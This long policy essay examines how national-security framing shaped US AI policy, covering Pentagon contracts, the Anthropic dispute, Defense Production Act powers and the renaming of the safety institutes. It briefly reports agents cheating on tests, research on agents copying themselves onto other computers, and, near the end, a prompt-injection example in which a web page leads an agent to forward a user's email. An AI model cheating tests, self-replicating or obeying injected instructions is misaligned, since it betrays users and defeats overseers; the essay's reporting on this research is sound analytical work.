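Khlaaf and Myers West argue persuasively that a capability test can't replace a hazard analysis. They offer much less evidence that the Pentagon has made this substitution, since they don't identify an American weapon or targeting system that officials approved under a looser standard. Companies wrote their safety frameworks mainly to decide when to release general-purpose models, and an officer could still apply MIL-STD-882 to a system built on one. The standard also acknowledges that software failure rates are hard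 to estimate, so engineers consider how much control the software has over dangerous equipment and test it more rigorously the more control it has. An approval file showing that an official accepted a benchmark score in place of that analysis would be much better evidence of the substitution.

Their claim that models of this kind can't solve problems outside their training data is also difficult to maintain now that such models find previously unknown software flaws. But the argument for thresholds still holds, because even a very capable model can fail in ways its users don't expect.

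### From usage policies to contracts

In 2018 Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, and the company promised not to build AI for weapons. Other leading developers later had similar restrictions. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it still prohibited using its models to develop weapons. Meta offered its Llama models to the American government for national-security work that November, and in December OpenAI announced that it would work with the weapons maker Anduril on defence against drones. Google dropped its ban in February 2025.

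AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) connects these changes to the Biden administration's "shift toward securitization of AI in 2024". The dates only partly fit. Biden issued his national-security memorandum on AI in October 2024, less than two weeks before Meta's announcement but nine months after OpenAI changed its policy. Google's own explanation is better evidence for the critics. The company used race framing to justify lifting a restriction on military work, citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead it.

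A public justification may not be the real motive. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) dates Anthropic's to July. For Google, $200 million is less than a thousandth of a year's revenue, so the contract alone probably didn't change its policy. The company might have hoped for larger contracts or better relations with the government, or it might have believed what it said about democracies.

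### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's contract led to a public dispute over who decides how the military may use a commercial model. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

In February 2026 Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The government normally reserves this label for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026). OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move.

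Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found one of the designations unlawful. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes her finding that the government could not "impose sweeping penalties" mainly because Anthropic had criticized its views. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, responded that the company was still a designated risk.

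On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national-security work the Pentagon considered authorized. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

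Officials used a security power against an American company after a disagreement over contract terms, which supports the claim that security framing makes it harder to limit military use of AI. The designation was not securitization in the strict sense, because nobody had to show that the nation's survival was at stake. One court accepted the officials' reasoning under one law, and another court rejected it under a different law.

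The dispute also shows that a company can accept the framing of AI as a race without accepting every military use. Dario Amodei, who wanted democracies to keep a military lead in AI, still refused to give up the two exceptions. His refusal may not have restricted the Pentagon much, because a competitor was ready to sign.

### Military AI before the race with China

Defenders of the security framing can point out that armies wanted AI long before anyone worried about Chinese AI. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which failed to produce the general advances in AI it sought for military use. Project Maven began in April 2017, three months before China published its AI plan. Robert Work, who launched it before joining the National Security Commission on AI, wanted software to help analysts who had more drone video than they could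 watch.

The history gives the defenders only limited support. According to the AI Now Institute, fear of Japanese dominance in AI was one of the reasons for the 1980s programme, so an earlier rivalry was already a reason to fund military AI. Maven is stronger support for their case, because analysts would have had too much video whatever China was doing.

The security framing probably affected AI companies more than the Pentagon, which already wanted the technology. In 2018, employees at a leading supplier objected to working for the military. By 2025, four leading developers had Pentagon contracts, and executives could describe the work as a defence of democracy. The war in Ukraine, declining support for idealism in Silicon Valley and a president hostile to corporate dissent could also explain some of that change. Company records would help separate these causes, particularly any that show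 what executives told each other about military work before they drafted the public explanation.

### The race as an argument against rules

The charge that the security framing weakens regulation at home predates ChatGPT. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress in 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a prepared answer in case anyone proposed breaking up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) traces this argument through the next five years of lobbying.

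In 2021 members of Congress proposed several antitrust bills that would have made the largest technology companies share data with competitors, or restricted their mergers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper calling the bills a threat to national security. It warned that foreign companies would gain access to American data without facing the same restrictions. Twelve former senior defence officials then signed a letter with a similar message. Politico later found that all twelve had ties to organisations funded by or linked to big technology companies.

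Business groups also cited competition with China to oppose privacy rules. A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a proposed federal privacy law could hurt the country in its "global race with China to lead the world in AI". The AI Now Institute replies that China has been adopting data-protection laws too and has taken antitrust action against Alibaba and Tencent. Since China also regulates its large technology companies, doing so in the US would not necessarily put the country at a disadvantage.

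Neither the antitrust bills nor the privacy bill became law, but that doesn't prove they failed because of the China argument. Californians, including House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the privacy bill because it would have overridden their state's stronger protections. And some officials rejected the argument outright. In his 2021 order on competition, Biden said that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The Trump administration continued antitrust cases against Google and Meta even as it talked about winning the AI race.

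The race argument also failed to save one of the biggest measures it was used to support, a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose to China. The House passed it in May 2025, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

### Does deregulation make a country safer?

Such arguments propose what the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, he defines it as the belief that each extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He asks whether giving up regulation would help a country win the race, without disputing that there is one. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a lead lasts, removing rules speeds up innovation, and the country ends up more secure.

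He disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules can reduce uncertainty for companies and attract investment. He also thinks that without oversight, the security dangers grow over time. AI would first make cyberattacks and mass disinformation easier, then put biological weapons within reach of small groups, and eventually lead competing states to deploy AGI they can't control.

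Abiri's argument about the first assumption is his strongest, at least for ordinary commercial and military advantages, because competitors can copy methods and hire the same kinds of people. Someone who expects AI to start improving itself could answer that even a short lead, at the right moment, might become permanent. His evidence on innovation is less direct because, as he acknowledges, much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. The effects of limiting exhaust fumes may not be a good guide to the effects of requiring a safety test for a new model.

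Even if Abiri is right on all three points, he has shown that deregulation in the name of the race is bad policy, not that the race caused deregulation. He notes that companies were citing competition as a reason to avoid rules before the debate turned to AI. A president who wanted fewer rules anyway might use the argument without being persuaded by it.

### The order Trump postponed

After Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, the White House drafted an order on AI and cybersecurity and invited company leaders to a signing ceremony on 21 May 2026. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington (Frazier and Rozenshtein, *AI Governance by Phone Call*, 2026).

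Most of the draft told federal agencies to strengthen their computer systems. The disputed part would have invited developers to give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 90 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Participation would have been voluntary, and the draft stated that it created no licensing requirement.

Trump's public reason was competition with China. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he told reporters, adding that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead. His former adviser David Sacks had called him that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement in practice, slow American companies and let China overtake them.

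People close to the decision gave other reasons. One told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomers" is a dismissive term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) also reports that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke with Trump in the hours before the postponement, and that an industry source questioned why the Treasury would lead work on software flaws. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reports another explanation, that several chief executives couldn't attend.

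Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) found one notable change to the review, a cut in the government's maximum time with a model from 90 days to 30. China's position in the race had hardly changed in those twelve days, so fear of China can't have been an absolute objection to the policy. That fear may have contributed to the shorter review, although no official has publicly explained the change.

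The China argument was also weaker than it sounded, because the review would have delayed a model's release, not its development. While officials tested one model, its developer could have kept using it internally and training the next. A company might have lost customers during a 90-day delay, which matters in a commercial race, but the delay would have done much less to slow a race to AGI.

The signed order is an odd result for both charges. Its regulation is weak because the White House kept the draft's statement on licensing, but the National Security Agency's test for which models to cover is classified, so outsiders can't check it. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order did "almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called it a "significant win for the military-industrial complex". Both criticisms can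 be right, because security agencies gained a role in the process but not the power to stop a release.

### Other causes, and rules that security arguments support

Dislike of regulation, pressure from a few wealthy executives and confusion inside the White House could each have delayed the May order, even without concern about competition with China. Much of Trump's AI policy could also have happened without that concern. For example, when he revoked Biden's AI order, he also revoked many of Biden's orders on subjects unrelated to a technology race.

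*The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) describes an administration that reduces the financial risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets for American AI and buys stakes in important suppliers, so "deregulation" only partly describes what the administration did next. The race framing has been at least as useful for getting government support as for avoiding regulation.

The security framing has also supported restrictions. Export controls are binding, and they closed a large market to Nvidia. Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's movement asked him to make testing of advanced models mandatory. The framing raised the stakes of the decision but did not determine it, since someone who believes that AI is vital to the nation can conclude either that the government should leave its developers alone or that doing so is too dangerous.

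### Researchers, companies and officials

Different groups were responsible for these developments, though critics sometimes blame "the AI safety community" for all of them. Companies chose to change their usage policies and sign defence contracts. Trump and Hegseth decided to punish Anthropic, and Trump postponed the order. In the fights over antitrust and privacy, the China argument came mostly from executives, trade associations and former defence officials.

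At least one security think tank, Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, recommended "non-regulatory approaches" to governing AI and contrasted them with Europe's legislation. But researchers who worried about catastrophic risk generally asked for more rules. Opponents attacked the May order because "doomers" wanted it. The 2022 chip controls, which Transformer links to people from AI governance research, also restricted American companies.

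By September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supported a coordinated slowdown for the sake of safety, but Trump refused because he saw AI as a contest with China, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The companies had previously made the same argument about China themselves.

The AI Now Institute argues that researchers' warnings about extinction strengthened the case for keeping AI from China by making it look all-powerful. It also argues that the warnings drew attention away from enforcing existing laws against harms that AI was already causing. The first claim is plausible, since officials did take ideas about AGI from safety researchers and use them as reasons to hurry. The second would need evidence that regulators dropped or delayed cases because their staff or money were diverted to work on catastrophic risk.

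Khlaaf and Myers West's charge applies more directly to researchers' own work, because safety researchers inside and outside the companies helped develop capability tests and the new kind of safety case. They mostly wanted to find dangerous models before release. If a military buyer treats a good result on such a test as proof that a targeting system is safe, the buyer is mainly at fault, along with any company that encouraged the mistake. Researchers would share the blame if they knew about that use and didn't object.

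## Why did people worried about AI risk work through security institutions?

Most of them expected the American government to get involved in advanced AI eventually, and thought its security institutions already had the authority to act. This argument, the policy-leverage defence, is a good reason to have advised those institutions, but a weaker reason to expect the resulting safety measures to last, because the laws behind them leave a great deal to the discretion of whoever holds office.

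### The case for going in

One of the fullest statements of the defence is *Working in US AI policy* (2019, revised 2023), a career guide from 80,000 Hours. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their careers, had Open Philanthropy as its largest funder. The guide argues that the American military has kept its position largely through better technology, so it will probably want a part in developing advanced AI. Elected officials rely on specialists, and few specialists in government were thinking about AI catastrophe. 80,000 Hours guessed that at least 20 senior offices would matter, so if one entrant in ten reaches a senior post, about 200 people would need to prepare.

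The guide listed congressional committees, the State Department and the National Science Foundation as well as security agencies, and generally ranked a policy job at a leading AI company above a similar one in Washington. It acknowledged that the typical person on this path would probably have little effect, and justified the path by the small chance of a very large effect. This argument is hard to test, since many careers that changed nothing would be consistent with it.

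Open Philanthropy reasoned similarly when it paid to set up CSET in 2019. It expected demands for government action on AI to grow, and thought the details of that action could matter a great deal. It backed Jason Matheny partly because its private conversations with defence and intelligence leaders suggested they found him credible.

Combined with what RAND's Jeff Alstott and others told Congress, these arguments make up a case with five premises:

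1. Security law lets the president act without waiting for new legislation.
2. Security agencies hold classified information and understand technologies that have both civilian and military uses.
3. Security arguments appeal to both parties.
4. The worst AI risks, such as engineered pathogens, cyberattacks and stolen models, really are security matters.
5. If people worried about AI risk stay away, others will define the problem.

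### Two legal powers

The first premise depends mostly on two laws, the Defense Production Act of 1950 and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

| | Defense Production Act, Title I | Defense Production Act, Title VII | Export Control Reform Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it | The president, or agencies acting for the president | The president, or agencies acting for the president | Mainly the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security |
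| What it can require | That companies put government orders first and, in some cases, accept them | That companies hand over information | That companies get a licence before sending controlled items abroad |
| Use in AI | A threat against Anthropic in 2026 | Biden's reporting duty of 2023 | Limits on chip sales to China |
| How it can end | A new order, or expiry of the Act | A new order, or expiry of the Act | A new rule, generous licensing or weak enforcement |

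Congress passed the Defense Production Act for the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two powers in Title I. One lets the government have its orders filled first, and officials regularly use it to buy things, including software. The other lets the president make a company accept a contract, or direct how the company distributes its goods and services. Trump and Biden both used this broader power to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic, but it remains largely untested. Before controlling the civilian supply of a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

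Title VII is much milder. Biden's 2023 order used it to require developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) covered the start of that reporting.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth probably meant Title I. If Hegseth had demanded Claude without the contract's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government could have argued that this was the same product on new terms. Anthropic could have replied that it didn't sell such a product, and companies may normally refuse to supply products they don't sell. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording arguably favours the government here. A demand to retrain Claude without its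 safety restrictions would have been harder to defend, since a retrained model looks more like a new product. Lawfare reports that by the end of the week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and turned to the supply-chain designation.

Congress also has to keep renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two lapses in the past 40 years, the latest in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft stopgap spending law, moved the next expiry date from 30 September 2026 to 11 December, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the stopgap became law in early September. A separate House bill would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters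 and public health emergencies. That would bring the law closer to the Copenhagen School's account of securitization, in which someone has to declare an emergency first.

Export-control law has moved the other way. The main statute lapsed in 2001, and for 17 years presidents kept the rules in force by renewing a declaration of national emergency. The 2018 Act made the authority permanent without requiring an emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need a licence and for which destinations. It can issue rules without first inviting public comment, and the Act shields most of its decisions from challenge in court. It can also impose an immediate licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia in August 2022. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

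Such wide discretion makes export controls as easy to loosen as to tighten. *The US AI policy landscape*, a 2025 guide from 80,000 Hours, gives semiconductors as an example. Trump's first administration mainly blacklisted particular Chinese firms, Biden restricted whole categories of advanced chips, and Trump rolled back those broad controls in 2025.

### Do the premises hold?

Security law lets a president act quickly, but it suits the safety agenda poorly. Officials can use Title VII to learn that a model is dangerous, and export controls to keep chips from a foreign buyer. Neither clearly lets them stop a company from releasing an unsafe model to Americans, a power Alstott wanted someone to have. Some civilian regulators can also act without Congress. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, has used existing consumer law to investigate deceptive claims about AI products.

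Security institutions have only some of the expertise needed to assess AI risks. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign weapons programmes that a university can't find out, and a government weapons biologist may be the best judge of whether a model's answer is dangerous. But 80,000 Hours reported that speakers lamented the government's lack of AI expertise at every national-security and technology conference it had attended. This shortage gave people who understood AI a reason to work in these institutions, where their skills were rare, but also a reason to doubt the institutions' judgement about AI.

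Both parties support security powers more reliably than they support any particular use of them. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes administrations of both parties using the Act to subsidise industries they favour. Biden's reporting duty rested on a defence law, but this did not protect it from party politics. Republicans called it overreach, and Trump revoked the order that contained it. After Hegseth threatened Anthropic, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

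Some of the worst AI risks are more clearly security matters than others. Security agencies exist to deal with adversaries, such as a terrorist with a designed pathogen, a hacker or a spy who steals model weights. But an AI system that malfunctions or escapes control may involve no human enemy. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) criticised Britain's renamed AI Security Institute for limiting its focus to harms with a clear perpetrator. It compared this to worrying about who is flying a plane while ignoring whether the plane is safe. This concern was at least partly misplaced, because five months later the institute launched a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control.

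Open Philanthropy funded CSET because it thought security officials were neglecting the risks of AI accidents and arms races, and it wanted to correct their view.

The claim that others would otherwise define the problem is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if safety-minded people had stayed away. It is supported by the fact that race framing was already common in Washington before CSET opened. Federal employees also told 80,000 Hours that they had more often stopped a harmful policy than brought about a very good one, and stopped policies leave few traces. But the same reasoning could excuse almost any job. It also assumes that newcomers don't draw more attention to an issue, and Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might do that and so bring about premature and harmful regulation. The argument is more convincing from someone who can name the decision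 they hope to change and the person who would otherwise make it.

### The price of working inside

Security work restricts who can take part and what they can say. Many posts require a clearance, which 80,000 Hours warns can be harder to get for people with many close friends who are foreign citizens, especially of countries the United States considers hostile. This puts people who know Chinese scientists well at a disadvantage, though their contacts would be useful for cooperation on safety. Officials who rely on classified evidence also can't show it to outside critics, so a mistaken estimate of a model's abilities or a rival's progress may go uncorrected for longer than it would in a published paper.

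The reporting duty that Biden imposed under the Defense Production Act ended as soon as Trump returned to office, although critics warn that security measures are hard to reverse. The legal precedent has lasted longer, and Rozenshtein notes that it makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. The Act has survived for 76 years, and the Congressional Research Service lists uses from expanding missile production to speeding up deliveries of baby formula. Congress can still take such powers back, as it did in 1953 when it let four of the Act's original seven titles expire, including those for requisitioning property and setting prices.

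Whoever wins the presidency inherits these powers. Biden used the Defense Production Act to invest in clean energy. In April 2026 Trump used it to support natural gas, declaring that the capacity to transport, process and store the fuel was essential to national defence. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The reversal was even sharper for AI. Biden had used the Act to find out whether models were safe, but Hegseth threatened to use it to override a developer's limits on what its model could do.

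People who work for the government face the same problem. White House staff have to advance the administration's policies whatever they think of them, so an election can leave someone in an influential post carrying out the opposite policy. Leaving doesn't always restore their influence either. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that ties to one party can shut people out of political posts while the other party holds the presidency.

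Advocates may also come to share the institution's goals. 80,000 Hours told readers that they would sometimes have to work on policies they actively disagreed with. It also relayed officials' advice to find someone rising quickly, win that person's trust and become indispensable. Anyone who spends ten years doing this has a strong incentive not to challenge a policy their patron cares about.

Open Philanthropy knew that CSET's direction depended on individuals, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. It gave CSET another large grant after he moved to the White House, so it was evidently still satisfied. It is unclear how often working in security changes people's goals. Comparing what the same people recommended before and after they took security jobs would help answer that question.

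### Using the channel without joining the race

A person can ask a security agency for help without wanting one country to win a race. In *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report for the defence think tank CNAS, former secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig argued that technological superiority is not the same as security, because it doesn't reduce accidents. He was warning a defence audience, many of whom sought that superiority. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report and later cited his argument when it funded CSET.

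80,000 Hours recommended jobs in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, but its aims for AI policy included reducing the risk of an arms race and slowing AI development if safety work couldn't keep up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, argued on national-security grounds for a decisive American lead.

These positions are easier to tell apart when a safety measure would also help China, because someone who mainly wants to win has a reason to oppose it, while someone who mainly wants to prevent a disaster has a reason to support it. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du defend such measures in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), arguing that the United States doesn't have to trust China to benefit from containing AI-enabled cyberattacks before they spread through software that both countries use. They argue for cooperation during the race and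 don't ask either government to slow down.

People who reject the race can still contribute to it through their work, because officials can adopt a proposal and ignore the reasons behind it. 80,000 Hours recognised part of this danger, warning that some kinds of government involvement could worsen "a race to the bottom on AI safety".

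## What did the security route achieve, and what did it cost?

The security route gave the American government early information about advanced models and helped official testing continue after "AI safety" fell out of favour in Washington. It didn't give anyone clear legal power to stop a dangerous model, and most of the gains depended on presidents and companies that could change their minds. Its main drawbacks were secrecy, especially in the United States, and the removal of some subjects, above all bias, from the testing institutes' work.

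### The reporting duty of 2023

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report safety tests of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. These included red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, since a much smaller model might help someone design a pathogen.

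Owners of computing clusters also had to report any with a theoretical top speed of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. Real training usually runs at less than half the theoretical speed, so it would take about a month. Reaching the reporting threshold at the numerical precision then common in training took roughly 100,000 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chips of the time. RAND's Jeff Alstott had wanted reporting to start at a tenth of that size.

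Companies began reporting in January 2024. That September the Commerce Department's export-control bureau proposed to make the reports quarterly, and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them. It never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so the reporting lasted just under a year. Officials seem never to have published an account of what they learned from the reports, or of any decision the reports changed.

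A civilian route could not have achieved this as quickly, at least not with legal force. In July 2023 seven companies had promised the White House that they would test their models and protect the weights, but they could drop those promises. Congress passed no law on advanced models that year. Ordinary legislation caught up later. Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses Biden's 10^26 threshold and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

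These laws took about two years longer, but a new president can't cancel them on the first day in office. Biden's duty was weak mainly because it rested on an executive order, and an order based on consumer law instead of defence law would have been just as easy to revoke. The order may also have made its threshold familiar, which would have helped the later laws even after the duty ended.

### The memorandum of October 2024

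Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued on 24 October 2024, gave the US AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two leading models before their release. It also directed the National Security Agency and the Energy Department to develop classified tests for hacking and nuclear dangers. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and required them to assess the risks of other high-impact uses.

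The security route extended AI rules to national-security systems, which a civilian route could not easily have reached. The White House budget office's March 2024 rules for civilian agencies' use of AI exempted those systems, so only a document addressed to the military and the intelligence agencies could fill the gap.

The same memorandum pressed those agencies to adopt AI faster and made protecting American AI companies from foreign spies an intelligence priority, so the limits came with militarization. The limits also had little time to become established, because three months later Trump ordered a review of everything done under Biden's AI order, which left the memorandum's status uncertain. The civilian rules were revised in April 2025, after the same change of government, but still required safeguards for high-impact uses, so in this case the civilian measure proved at least as durable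 as the memorandum's limits.

### Two institutes, before and after

Britain and the United States both founded AI safety institutes around the Bletchley summit of November 2023. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, and the United States followed in June.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| British remit | Misuse, effects on society, weak safeguards, loss of human control | Serious risks with security implications, including crime; bias and free speech excluded |
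| British staff and money | More than 30 technical staff in spring 2024; £100 million in start-up funding | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 |
| British publications | Tests of hacking, chemistry, biology, safeguards and bias | Tests of self-replication and safeguards, a report on trends in AI, grants for alignment research |
| American remit | Testing and guidance on safety, including harm to individual rights | Voluntary standards, and tests for hacking, biological and chemical risks and for dangers in foreign models |
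| American staff and money | A small team; up to $10 million a year | Still small, after departures; up to $10 million for 2026 |
| American publications | Tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, some done with Britain; draft guidance on misuse | Evaluations of Chinese models and work on AI agents, until publication stopped in 2026 |

The British institute lost one subject from its remit but kept growing. The Center for AI Policy listed the harms in the institute's new remit as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government set up a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. But Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

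He was mostly right about research on loss of control. In April 2025 the institute published tests of whether AI agents could copy themselves onto other computers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December covered loss of control, and in February 2026 the government announced the first grants from the institute's alignment fund, to 60 projects. The institute also continued to study how AI persuades people and how they become emotionally dependent on it. The new name was therefore a poor guide to the research agenda, except on bias, which the institute had tested for in image models in early 2024.

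The words "safety" and "security" have never had consistent meanings in AI policy. The Center for AI Policy uses "safety" for harm in general and "security" where there is an attacker. But Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, found people in British policy using "AI safety" to mean guarding against misuse and "AI security" to mean defending systems against new threats. She dates the merging of AI with cybersecurity in British policy to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which some officials called a "Sputnik moment". If she is right, the change of name came more than two years after the shift began.

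American policy had also started to move before the renaming. In November 2024, under Biden, the US institute formed a task force with defence, intelligence and energy officials to test models for national-security risks. The Trump administration went further. WIRED reported in March 2025 that new instructions to the institute's outside partners had dropped mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a largely national-security remit, though he also complained that censorship and regulation had been imposed "under the guise of national security".

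It isn't clear whether the American centre continued to study loss of control. In its 2025 announcement, the centre referred to "demonstrable risks" and named hacking and weapons. It did publish findings on AI agents that cheated on tests, which is relevant to loss of control, and in early 2026 it asked the public how to secure such agents. The public evidence ends there. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, describes members of Congress asking in August why the centre had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

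### Did the security name save the American centre?

The best argument for the change is that it may have kept the centre open. Trump had revoked the order that gave the original institute much of its work, and Vance had dismissed safety worries in Paris. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill to establish the centre in law as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year through 2032. Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that too little and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

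The security framing attracted both parties, as its defenders expected. But the centre's budget is still about $10 million, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. The centre has also struggled to keep a leader. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, leaving the head of the centre's parent agency in charge (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

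By October the government had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that three of its senior officials would answer to the White House's science adviser and its cyber director. Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might soften or bury unwelcome findings. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

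The British institute adopted a security name without any of this turmoil, which suggests that the security framing didn't cause it. A president who wanted control of the centre could have taken it whatever the centre was called. The framing probably did make the silence easier to defend, because an agency that tests for weapons risks always has some reason not to publish.

Some of its work still appears through partners. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre, whose answers could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. The government chose the subject after Scale asked which national-security area to start with. This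 is useful safety research, but it also shows how the national-security framing determines which topics are tested, since nobody asked for a test of whether a model gives worse medical advice to women.

### Was bias worth giving up?

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier argued in The Regulatory Review that government should narrow its AI agenda to concentrate on abilities that AI makes newly available, such as designing pathogens without scientific training. He considered discrimination and deceptive media older problems that existing law can handle with modest changes, and he added that dropping them from the agenda would spare small companies the cost of complying with broad AI rules. He treated privacy as a harder case because AI can infer an illness or a pregnancy that a person never disclosed.

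Frazier's argument is about regulation, though, and the two institutes produced evidence rather than rules. Existing law is a good reason not to write a new bias statute, but a weaker reason to stop measuring bias. A worker who suspects that a hiring model rejected her because of her age already has a law to rely on, but she can't inspect the model. A public body with privileged access to models could have tested it.

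The narrower focus may have protected the institutes politically. The Center for AI Policy noted that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan issue, and it didn't think American officials should waste time fighting over the name. It is hard to say whether the institutes had to give up work on bias to survive. Britain's Labour government wasn't hostile to such work in general, and no public document shows that it would have cut the British institute's funding over it.

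### Securing the models or securing the laboratories

Some specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers manipulate AI models, had worked for years on flaws in the models themselves. But they complain that "AI security" increasingly means keeping China from stealing a few American companies' models.

The two jobs need different skills. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker can hide instructions in a web page so that an AI agent reading the page forwards its user's private email. Other attackers corrupt a model's training data. Better security on a laboratory's servers prevents neither attack. Programmers can usually repair a flaw in ordinary software with a patch, but a model that can be manipulated into revealing private data may need retraining, or its owner may have to accept the risk.

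Recent American policy gives the complaint some support. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests the White House prepared under its June 2026 order measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced models. This does not address whether outsiders can hijack the models themselves.

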